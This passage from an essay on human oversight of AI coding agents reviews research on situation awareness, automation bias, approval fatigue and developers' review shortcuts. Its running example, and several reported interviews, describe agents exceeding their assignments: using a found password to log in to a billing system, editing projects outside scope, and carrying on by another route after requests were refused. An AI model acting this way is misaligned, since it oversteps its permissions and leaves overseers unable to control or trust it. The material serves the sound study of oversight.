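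Both arguments seem right, but about different faults. An experienced programmer has good reason to trust her recognition of a bad matching rule. She has much less reason to trust her impression that the agent has kept to its assignment, unless she has often found out afterwards whether it did. Her expertise is fractionated, and she is likely to feel equally sure in both cases. Her skill with matching rules may also fade if she only monitors code instead of writing it. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

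### Can programmers judge AI-generated code by reading it?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. The assertions in this study stated what should be true of a function's result. Some researchers hope programmers can review short assertions like these instead of reading all the code an AI system writes.

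Each programmer looked at ten short functions in an online survey. Every function came with a description of what it should do and an AI-generated assertion. Half of the assertions were correct. Participants could assume that the functions worked. They judged whether each assertion described the function's behaviour accurately, then rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

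One of the functions returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion for this function looked plausible, but it would reject a correct answer if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion caught the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

These programmers did better than guessing overall, accepting 74% of the correct assertions and only 51% of the incorrect ones. But a check this weak would achieve little. If 10 out of every 100 assertions were wrong and the same rates applied, a reviewer would catch about 5 of the wrong ones but also reject about 23 correct ones. About 7% of the assertions she accepted would still be wrong, compared with 10% of the original set.

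Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Expertise may still help people oversee AI systems, because most participants had between one and ten years of experience and few were veterans. Kahneman and Klein's second condition may also explain the result, since people can program for years without much practice at judging other people's assertions and finding out whether they judged correctly.

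The study also bears on whether fluent text misleads people. Some assertions came with an AI-generated comment explaining them, but the comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exactly right. Programmers who saw a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked were less accurate than those who saw an exact one. They were also more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99).

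In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. Of the 12 responses that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Developers may have fallen back on intuition when an assertion was hard, so we can't be sure that intuition caused the errors. But in the main experiment, programmers who caught a faulty assertion took longer on average (123 seconds) than those who accepted one (97 seconds).

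The study has important limits. It used assertions written by older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and each assertion concerned a single short function. Kaufman and colleagues think longer code would make the problem worse, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They designed the experiment to study comments and did not expect the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so their analysis of it is exploratory. The gap is large, though, and they cite a 2024 study by Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun in which people also tended to accept incorrect code suggestions.

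Judging an assertion also differs from judging an agent's actions. An operator who checks a script for logins doesn't have to follow its logic in the same way. The developers in the follow-up did well when they could compare an assertion with the description one requirement at a time. For example, one of them quickly noticed that an assertion never checked whether the numbers were integers. Comparing the systems a script touches with those named in the assignment is similar and probably easier.

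### Unease and reassurance

An operator may do well to take a feeling that something is wrong more seriously than a feeling that all is well. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. In one case from the fireground interviews, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the seat of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would.

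Such stories usually come from people whose hunches were right. An operator's hunches will often be wrong, as the programmers' were when they rejected a quarter of the correct assertions. But she can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes if a quick check will settle it, such as searching the script for logins. Feeling at ease is much less informative than a hunch, particularly about the kinds of fault she has missed without ever being told.

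## What does an overseer need to be aware of, and how is that measured?

An operator can feel at ease with an AI agent without knowing what it is doing. To test what operators know, researchers measure their situation awareness, a concept that began in aviation and that the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report written largely with military operations in mind, splits Endsley's definition into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

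The concept of situation awareness has spread well beyond aviation. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,860 studies published up to April 2024, with more on driving (600) and health care (572) than on aviation (428).

### How a frame connects the three levels

In the customer-records example, the operator perceives the line that updates `billing_accounts` when she reads it. She comprehends it if she realises that the table is in the billing system, which was not part of the assignment. She projects its effects if she foresees that the script will merge the billing records of different people who share an email address, and that some of them will get the wrong bills.

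The operator's frame connects these levels. Endsley's term is "mental model". In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she writes that people use mental models to direct their attention, combine what they notice into an understanding, and predict what comes next. A mental model is usually general, such as what the operator knows about how agents handle passwords. The operator's frame is narrower, because it is her account of what this agent is doing this morning.

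Suppose the overseer's frame is that the agent is working only in the sales database. She can read every line of the script, notice `billing_accounts`, remember that the agent opened a settings file, and still conclude that the billing system is safe. Her forecast is sensible given what she believes. Telling her to look more carefully wouldn't help, because she has already seen the line that matters.

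Klein, Moon and Hoffman treat situation awareness as the knowledge a person has reached and sensemaking as the process of reaching it. Endsley thinks this overstates the role of sensemaking. She argues that people usually become aware of a situation instantly, by recognising a pattern, and that sensemaking is mostly about past events. Either way, a test of awareness measures what the operator believes at one moment, not how she came to believe it or what would change her mind.

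### Awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork

An operator has more to track when the system she supervises makes its own decisions. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley argues that people who work with AI systems need taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness.

Taskwork awareness concerns the job itself, such as which databases the company has and which records really are duplicates. Agent awareness concerns the AI system's behaviour and reliability, such as what the agent is doing now and how often it gets a merge wrong. Teamwork awareness concerns how the person and the system coordinate. For example, the operator needs to know whether the agent will ask again before it touches another system, or whether one click approves everything in the script.

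People can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A database administrator might know every table but not know that the agent can read passwords from a settings file. The National Academies add that people need some awareness of their own state, so that someone who is tired or overloaded can pass work to a colleague.

Endsley also distinguishes transparency from explainability. A transparent system shows the operator what it is doing and what it is about to do. An explainable system gives her the reasons for its actions, mostly afterwards, which improves her mental model for next time. For example, a permission prompt would be more transparent if it listed the systems that a script will log in to. An agent would be giving an explanation if it described why it had merged the billing records yesterday.

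The National Academies expect people to rely on transparency when decisions are urgent, because there is no time to digest explanations. An operator looking at a permission prompt usually has time, if she chooses to take it, so both transparency and explanations could help her.

There is some evidence that transparency helps people judge an AI system's recommendations. The National Academies describe a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people could accept or reject the recommendations of an "intelligent agent". Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty as well raised correct rejections by another 14%, but correct acceptances by only 2%. This is encouraging for oversight, since most of an overseer's job is rejecting bad actions. Explanations are riskier, because some studies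 have found that they lead people to rely on a system too much, even when they add no meaningful new information.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

Endsley measures awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. A person carries out a task in a simulator. The researchers stop the simulation at a moment she can't predict, blank her display and ask her about the situation. They score her answers against what was happening when the simulation stopped.

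In the customer-records example, a test like this might blank the operator's screen after she has read the script, just as she is about to answer the permission prompt.

| Level | Question | True answer | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which tables does the script update? | `customers` and `billing_accounts` | `customers` and `billing_accounts` | 1 |
| Perception | What has the agent opened besides the database tables? | A settings file | A settings file | 1 |
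| Comprehension | Which systems are the two tables in? | The sales database and the billing system | The sales database | 0 |
| Comprehension | What does the script use from the settings file? | The password for the billing system | The address of the sales database | 0 |
| Projection | Which systems will hold changed records once the script has run? | The sales database and the billing system | The sales database | 0 |
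| Projection | Which backups would you need to undo a bad merge? | Sales and billing | Sales | 0 |

She gets both perception questions right and the other four wrong. All four mistakes follow from her belief that the script stays inside the sales database. Her individual answers show this, whereas a total of two out of six would wrongly make her look inattentive. An operator who had stopped reading would probably miss the perception questions too, and that operator's mistakes would be less likely to follow from a single belief.

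Six questions are too few to diagnose anyone, and real studies stop the task several times. A deeper problem is that whoever writes the questions must already know about the billing login. Researchers using a simulator know because they put it there, but in live work nobody has the answers in advance. A safety team that shared the operator's frame might write all six questions about the sales database and give her full marks.

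A question can also change the awareness it is supposed to measure. When someone asks the operator which systems the two tables are in, she may start to wonder about it. This is a problem for researchers who want to know what she would have done if nobody had asked.

### Self-ratings and real-time probes

Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier than measuring it objectively, but Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which these ratings correlated very poorly with objective measures. Her reasons include limited feedback and poor mental models, but the simplest is that people can't account for information they don't know they are missing. The operator in the table would probably give herself a high rating.

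Self-ratings can be confusing. In a 2023 survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, which Endsley cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported they had become more complacent and 21% that they relied on Autopilot too much. Endsley suggests both beliefs could be partly right. Drivers with Autopilot are freer to look around, so their awareness may sometimes be better than usual and at other times much worse. But they can't tell when it is worse, so they don't know when to pay more attention.

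A self-rating is still useful as a measure of confidence. According to Endsley, people who think their awareness is poor tend to act cautiously and gather more information. An operator who scores badly on awareness is therefore in more danger if she rates herself highly than if she knows her awareness is poor.

Real-time probes are a compromise in which researchers ask questions while the task continues and the display stays on. In the best-known version, they also time the answers, on the theory that someone with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to find it. This suits supervising an agent, because an operator can open a log whenever she likes and doesn't need to memorise it. On SAGAT, she could lose marks for forgetting a filename that she could look up in two seconds.

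But a test that relies on speed could easily miss a wrong frame. An operator with a wrong frame might answer "the sales database" at once when asked which system the tables were in. Answering questions also takes her attention away from the task. Accuracy matters more than speed for finding a wrong frame, so SAGAT seems the better choice if interrupting the work is acceptable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

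Long before anyone supervised an AI agent, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is hard to stay aware while monitoring a machine. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over the control of physical processes. Designers often saw the human operator as unreliable and wanted to eliminate him. But they left him the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, so his job became an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones.

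One of these tasks was to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may no longer be skilled at running the plant. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving strangely.

An overseer also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information. For cars, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite an estimate that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control.

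Simply watching a system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A common remedy was to make operators write down readings in a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking through an AI system's permission prompts by reflex is a similar failure.

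Bainbridge used the phrase "impossible task" for a different problem, monitoring a computer's decisions. A computer can weigh more information than an operator can, and do it faster, so the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear what the operator should base this assessment on.

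Operators of AI agents are a little better off, because an agent that asks for permission will wait for an answer. If they know what to check, they can also check some things, such as a script's logins, without working as fast as the agent. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) draws a similar point from Bainbridge, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

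Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In Bainbridge's example, a control system keeps correcting a drifting variable, so nobody sees the trend until the system can no longer correct it. An AI agent that works around every obstacle could have a similar effect. If it lacks the access to finish a merge but finds a password and carries on, the operator sees a smooth run instead of the error message that would have alerted her.

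### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task in which participants made decisions with the help of an expert system, an early form of AI. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions. Later the expert system failed, and participants had to manage without it. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

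Comprehension suffered most, as participants still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Such a shift would produce scores similar to those in the table, but their participants had probably thought too little about the information, whereas the operator has thought about it and reached the wrong conclusion.

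The evidence is mixed on whether people should keep as much of the work as possible. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested many ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. People recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But their awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because this left them more time to look around.

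*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) looks for an overall pattern across 18 experiments. It ranks systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as gathering information, or does more of the work within a stage.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These declines were most likely once a system selected actions as well as analysing information, and AI agents both select actions and carry them out.

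Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers, calls this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Endsley describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. If this is right, a better agent could leave its operator less prepared for when it fails.

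The finding is still influential. Johnson (2025) takes it as the starting point for work on how people and machines should share tasks in industry. But Kaber has objected that individual experiments give inconsistent results. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. They would prefer researchers to study complex work directly and derive design principles from the results.

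In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off and argues that adjusting the model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Research on driving does not clearly support either side. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. For example, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not find this.

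The general direction of Onnasch and colleagues' result is believable, especially since Bainbridge had given good reasons to expect it. But the result is a poor basis for estimating how much awareness an operator loses by handing a database to an agent, because the 18 experiments predate today's agents by a decade and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts apply fairly strongly to a person supervising thousands of lines of code.

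### Has anyone measured this in people who supervise AI agents?

It is unclear how many researchers have measured the awareness of people overseeing AI agents. Fang and colleagues' review can't settle this because it only covers studies up to April 2024, before agents such as Claude Code existed. But in its category for autonomous systems, the review lists robots, drones and software agents as the subjects whose awareness is studied, rather than the people in charge of them.

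*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a newer paper with the same emphasis, proposes ten requirements for AI systems that advise people such as air traffic controllers. One is that the system should keep an estimate of the operator's situation awareness. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure anyone's awareness.

Yan's experiment with simulated agent actions comes closer to what an operator does. It showed that people approved most of the overreaching actions, but not why. They might not have noticed what the agent was doing, noticed but misunderstood it, or understood it and not minded. Asking SAGAT questions just before each approval could help distinguish these explanations. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, since an agent's log already records much of the true state.

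### Is situation awareness just a label?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have called situation awareness a "folk model", a familiar idea that sounds like an explanation but only renames the problem. For example, an investigator might say that the operator approved the script because she had lost situation awareness, when his only evidence of the loss is that she approved the script. This explanation is circular, and no evidence could disprove it.

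Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge that is separate from the decisions and performance that follow from it, and that researchers can measure separately. The operator's answers in the table are wrong before she clicks anything. She might still perform well by rejecting the script for an unrelated reason, such as a bug in the matching rule, so good performance doesn't show that she had good awareness.

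Awareness should still predict performance more often than not. Endsley found 47 studies in which it did, but critics have pointed out that her meta-analysis included only statistically significant positive correlations, on the grounds that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. Selecting studies this way guarantees that awareness will appear to predict performance, and it exaggerates how well.

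Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is serious for accident reports, where the investigator already knows the outcome and can work backwards from it. It is much weaker against a test that scores people's answers before anyone knows the outcome. Even then, a low score shows only where the problem is. The table shows that the operator misunderstood what the script would do, but to explain why, an investigator would need to know about her thirty uneventful approvals.

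Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues, whose view Hildebrandt summarises, think that situation awareness in a complex organisation is spread across people and machines, and that researchers have been looking for it in the wrong place. When the operator sees the permission prompt, the agent's log records the billing login, and a colleague in accounts may know that nobody should touch billing records this week. Together, the log and the colleague have all the information needed to stop the script, but it hasn't reached the operator.

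Under Endsley's stricter definition of team awareness, every member must have the awareness that their own responsibilities require, so it doesn't help if someone else has the information. This seems the right standard for an operator who is the only person who can say no.

The distributed view is more useful for a safety team. One investigator might know that the agent read a password, while another knows that billing records changed overnight. Each could correctly answer every question about her own part of the investigation, and the team could still take weeks to connect the two facts.

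## How is the overseer's task defined on paper, and how is it understood in practice?

Whether an operator knows enough to stop a script depends on what her job is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes that job in law, at least for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. A company that supplies such a system must build and deliver it so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it can:

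- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware that they may be prone to automation bias when they use its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amended *Article 113* sets a date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The hospital's head-scan tool would probably belong to this group. The agent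 that merges customer records probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer would have to work out the operator's duties itself.

Even as a guide, the list leaves much unspecified for someone overseeing an agent. Three of the five abilities concern the system's output, and the other two concern its operation. Operation would include an agent's commands and logins, but an overseer who pictures a system that gives recommendations could easily conclude that her job is to check answers.

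The duty to make oversight possible also falls largely on the supplier. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on the supplier does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An operator can know that people trust AI systems too much and still approve her thirtieth prompt because she is behind schedule.

### Three aims that make for different jobs

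Gaube and colleagues go further than the Act in describing who does what. They separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the procedures they follow. The oversight layer has its own people, tools and procedures. In the hospital, for example, it includes the software that records diagnoses for audits and the time the senior radiologist gets to audit them.

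They divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of work. In real-time oversight, someone watches the system as it runs and stops or corrects individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means looking at many cases, often over days or weeks, and retraining the system or changing how people work with it. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

In the customer-records example, the operator does real-time oversight when she answers the permission prompt. A colleague who reads a month of logs and notices that the agent often uses passwords it comes across does systemic oversight. A compliance officer who asks why an agent was changing billing records at all has a third task, and might care little whether the merge was correct.

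Gaube and colleagues also describe three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before: handover, error detection and synergy.

If the aim is handover, the overseer takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. The operator would have to be ready to finish the merge by hand, so she would need to know how far the agent had got and where the backups were. She would have no particular reason to inspect a script that seemed to be running well.

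If the aim is error detection, the overseer has to look for faults in the agent's script and decide whether to override the agent. Her success depends on whether the faults are detectable, whether she can recognise them and whether she can intervene effectively. If the prompt shows only the script's filename, she can't detect the billing login inside it without opening the file.

If the goal is synergy, the overseer has to override the agent when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, ideally so that they do better together than either would alone. Needless interventions therefore count as errors. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers rejected a quarter of the correct assertions. That would be a fairly good result if false alarms did little harm, but a bad one if the aim was synergy.

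A manager who tells an operator to "oversee the agent" could have any of these aims in mind. The operator might prepare for a handover while the manager assumes she is looking for errors, and neither would notice the misunderstanding until an error got through.

On paper, someone should have defined the overseer's task in advance. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight doesn't arise incidentally, and that an organisation must assign people to it and train them. They also warn that poor arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A programmer who starts an agent on her own laptop may never have been assigned to oversee it, in which case she decides for herself what the job is.

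### What developers do when they oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers what overseeing an agent meant to them, without giving them a definition. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and nearly all used agents several times a week or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because developers at other firms worried about confidentiality. The findings therefore mostly reflect experienced people at a rich technology company.

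The developers described four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work. In prior control, they set limits and gave standing instructions. One developer maintained a list of things the agent must never delete, and another kept improving a file that explained the codebase to the agent. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, whatever they did.

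In co-planning, developers drafted plans with the agent, broke large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. One developer had learned from bad experience not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, lose track of it hours later and make a different one.

Most of the developers never intended to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did look mostly skimmed. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long. Stepping in was also frustrating. One developer found that a confused agent did not recover when given better information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

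Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which were quick to finish and easy to check afterwards. If so, the finding may not apply to agents that work alone for hours.

Developers discussed later review more than any other form of oversight. They compared the new code with the old, ran tests and sometimes had another language model check the code. How much they reviewed depended on the project. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues might have to make decisions based on how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

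Review was hard partly because the developers hadn't written the code. One developer spent quite a while trying to understand a program just to make a very small change, something like changing a font size. When a developer asked the agent to fix a fault, the agent might also alter something else, so the developer had to review the code again.

The written definitions focus on people monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping a system that is already running. The developers interviewed, however, did much of their work before the agent ran and very little while it was running. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that developers sometimes planned and set limits specifically to prevent failures, though they don't propose redefining oversight to include good engineering habits. The division into four forms partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during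 and after an agent's work.

### Four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work

Reviewing everything took too long, so the developers used heuristics. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four, and the merge script in the customer-records example could get past all of them.

Several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did. One looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between. This shortcut works only if agents stick to their plans and the plans mention everything important. Suppose the plan for the merge was to find the duplicates and then merge them. The operator would be right to approve it, but she would not learn from it that the agent added a billing login while writing the script.

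Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which assumes the tests cover everything that matters. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But people can only test for problems they have thought of. The operator's tests would probably check whether the script merged the right records, but they would check for logins to other systems only if somebody had foreseen them. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on patches that pass their tests but don't work.

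The third shortcut was to skim, assuming that serious problems are visible at a glance. One developer looked over the functions' names and inputs, then compared the agent's summary with its stated reasoning and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Another asked for a diagram of how data moved through the code, which was useful for checking large changes. Such a diagram might reveal the billing system if the agent drew it accurately, but the agent's summary could leave out the login.

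Finally, developers trusted agents with material they didn't know themselves, assuming that the agents did. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers were similar. That confidence is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but much less so if they tend to make the same ones.

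Trusting an agent on work the operator doesn't know is the hardest of the four shortcuts to defend. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition imply that people should trust their impressions least where they have no practice. If the operator had never worked with the billing system, she would have good reason to get help with the login code, but this shortcut would lead her to accept the code instead.

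### Watching developers and asking about permissions

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers at work rather than relying on interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Each developer brought a task from a current project, spent about 40 minutes on it with their usual agent while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised agents.

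Before the drawing began, the researchers showed the developers Sheridan's framework, an older account of how people supervise machines such as aircraft autopilots. It has five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues identified seven stages from the diagrams and observations: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets. The assets are mostly files of instructions and project knowledge that the agent uses in later tasks. The person who supervises the agent in real time also updates these files, which is a modest form of systemic oversight.

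Sheridan's framework has no stage for waiting, but the developers made a point of distinguishing waiting from monitoring. While an agent worked, one developer planned the next task and another sometimes watched YouTube. The developers also treated review as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had included that kind of checking in monitoring. One developer used review to look for gaps between what they had intended and the result, because a plan could never capture everything they wanted.

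Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. The first 30 they coded contained 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts are weak evidence of how developers spend their time, since people don't post about everything they do and the researchers had selected discussions rich in material on supervision. The counts do fit what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard in their interviews.

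Many of the Reddit users put their effort into planning so that they could leave the agent alone afterwards, in one case for days. Some of their plans were much more useful for oversight than a list of steps. One developer wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. Another checked finished work for anything outside the plan and treated it as a problem "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own". Either habit could have exposed the billing login. An operator who compares the agent's work with a plan can therefore check a wider range of things.

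Salerno and colleagues studied permission decisions, and their results seem to conflict with the finding that live monitoring is rare. They held their 18 interviews between June and August 2026, about a year after Dhanorkar and colleagues. In the survey that followed, 107 of the 115 respondents answered the questions about permissions. They could choose several answers, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task when necessary. Fewer said they checked the result at the end (52%), set limits in advance (50%) or let the agent run with little monitoring (40%).

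Live monitoring may have become more common within a year, but there are simpler explanations. People can step in when necessary without watching continuously, so someone who glances at the screen a few times an hour could truthfully give this answer. Respondents may also have overstated their diligence. They were more confident than the interviewees about how well they understood their agents. 73% claimed full understanding, while almost half the interviewees described theirs as partial or absent.

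### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed read each request and found it exhausting. Another was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read anything.

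The survey answers show how much people's habits vary.

| What respondents said they do with permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file named in the request | 32% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

A third of the respondents also admitted they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher.

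Most respondents (77%) looked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but it depends on what the request shows, and the prompt for `merge_customers.py` shows nothing unexpected.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users have become less likely to reject prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. An operator who sees thirty prompts in a morning would reject about two at the first rate and about one at the second. The mix of requests may have changed, so users haven't necessarily become more careless.

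A high approval rate is consistent with respondents' reports that they read carefully, because most requests are probably safe. The rate also doesn't show what people were looking for. A break would help an operator who was too tired to read the merge script, but it wouldn't help an alert operator who searched the script only for bugs.

For similar reasons, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An operator may have approved a certain kind of action only because she was in a hurry, and software that learns from her clicks could mistake this for a preference.

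### Sensible economy, or a narrower job?

Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about the shortcuts. One researcher considered them risky, and another saw them as a way of coping. After going back to the reasons the developers had given, they concluded that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary. In their view, people who oversee fast and complex systems will always have to settle for supervision that is good enough.

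This view has considerable merit. The developers matched their effort to the stakes, reading code for important systems closely and giving agents more freedom on prototypes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. Reading everything isn't a reliable alternative, given how many faulty assertions the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed. A developer faced with thousands of lines may well do better to spend an hour writing good tests. Limits set in advance have one advantage even over tests, because an agent that can't reach the billing system can't change it even when the operator is too tired to check carefully.

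But the shortcuts are efficient only if they work well enough, and none of the three research teams checked developers' approvals against a set of known faults. The developers' own satisfaction is poor evidence that the shortcuts work, because developers get so little feedback.

The shortcuts are also weak because the plan, the summary and often the tests come from the agent whose work the developer is checking. Developers mostly use them to judge the finished code, so they can overlook what the agent did along the way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, but only 26% watched which files it read. The agent in the customer-records example found the billing password by reading a file. Two-thirds said they checked the agent's reasoning or logs, where the login might appear, although 42% sometimes cut this short or skipped it.

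Agents sometimes exceed their assignments in ways that checking only the requested change could miss. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it also changed others. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within its limits.

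Developers are only partly to blame for this. Their tools usually show code changes in a clear comparison, but a record of everything the agent opened can be hard to find or follow. In the survey, 46% of respondents wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed.

The shortcuts therefore seem sensible if the overseer's task is to check that the code works, but too narrow if it is also to check that the agent kept to its assignment. It matters whether the person using a shortcut remembers what it leaves out. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study stopped critiquing every step because it was too slow, and wrote detailed specifications for the agent to follow instead. That developer had knowingly given up some scrutiny for speed, and could reconsider if agents began to stray from their specifications. The developer who looked only at the plan and the result said that the end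 was "the only thing that matters". Someone who believes this has no reason to check which systems an agent logged in to, even when there is plenty of time.

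## What happens when overseers check for the wrong thing?

The studies of working developers could not show how many faults the shortcuts let through, because nobody knew which faults were there. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew the faults because they controlled the code that an AI coding agent produced. Each of 36 programmers used the agent on six short Python tasks. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On another two, it had a silent fault, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the automated checks. On the remaining two, the fault was visible, because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

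Participants could submit a task only after the code passed automated checks. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

The researchers have usable results for 71 of the 72 silent faults. Participants fixed 28 of them (39%).

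### A billing program that ignores refunds

In one task, the agent wrote a program to calculate each club member's total charges. It was supposed to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have a total of $50 instead of zero.

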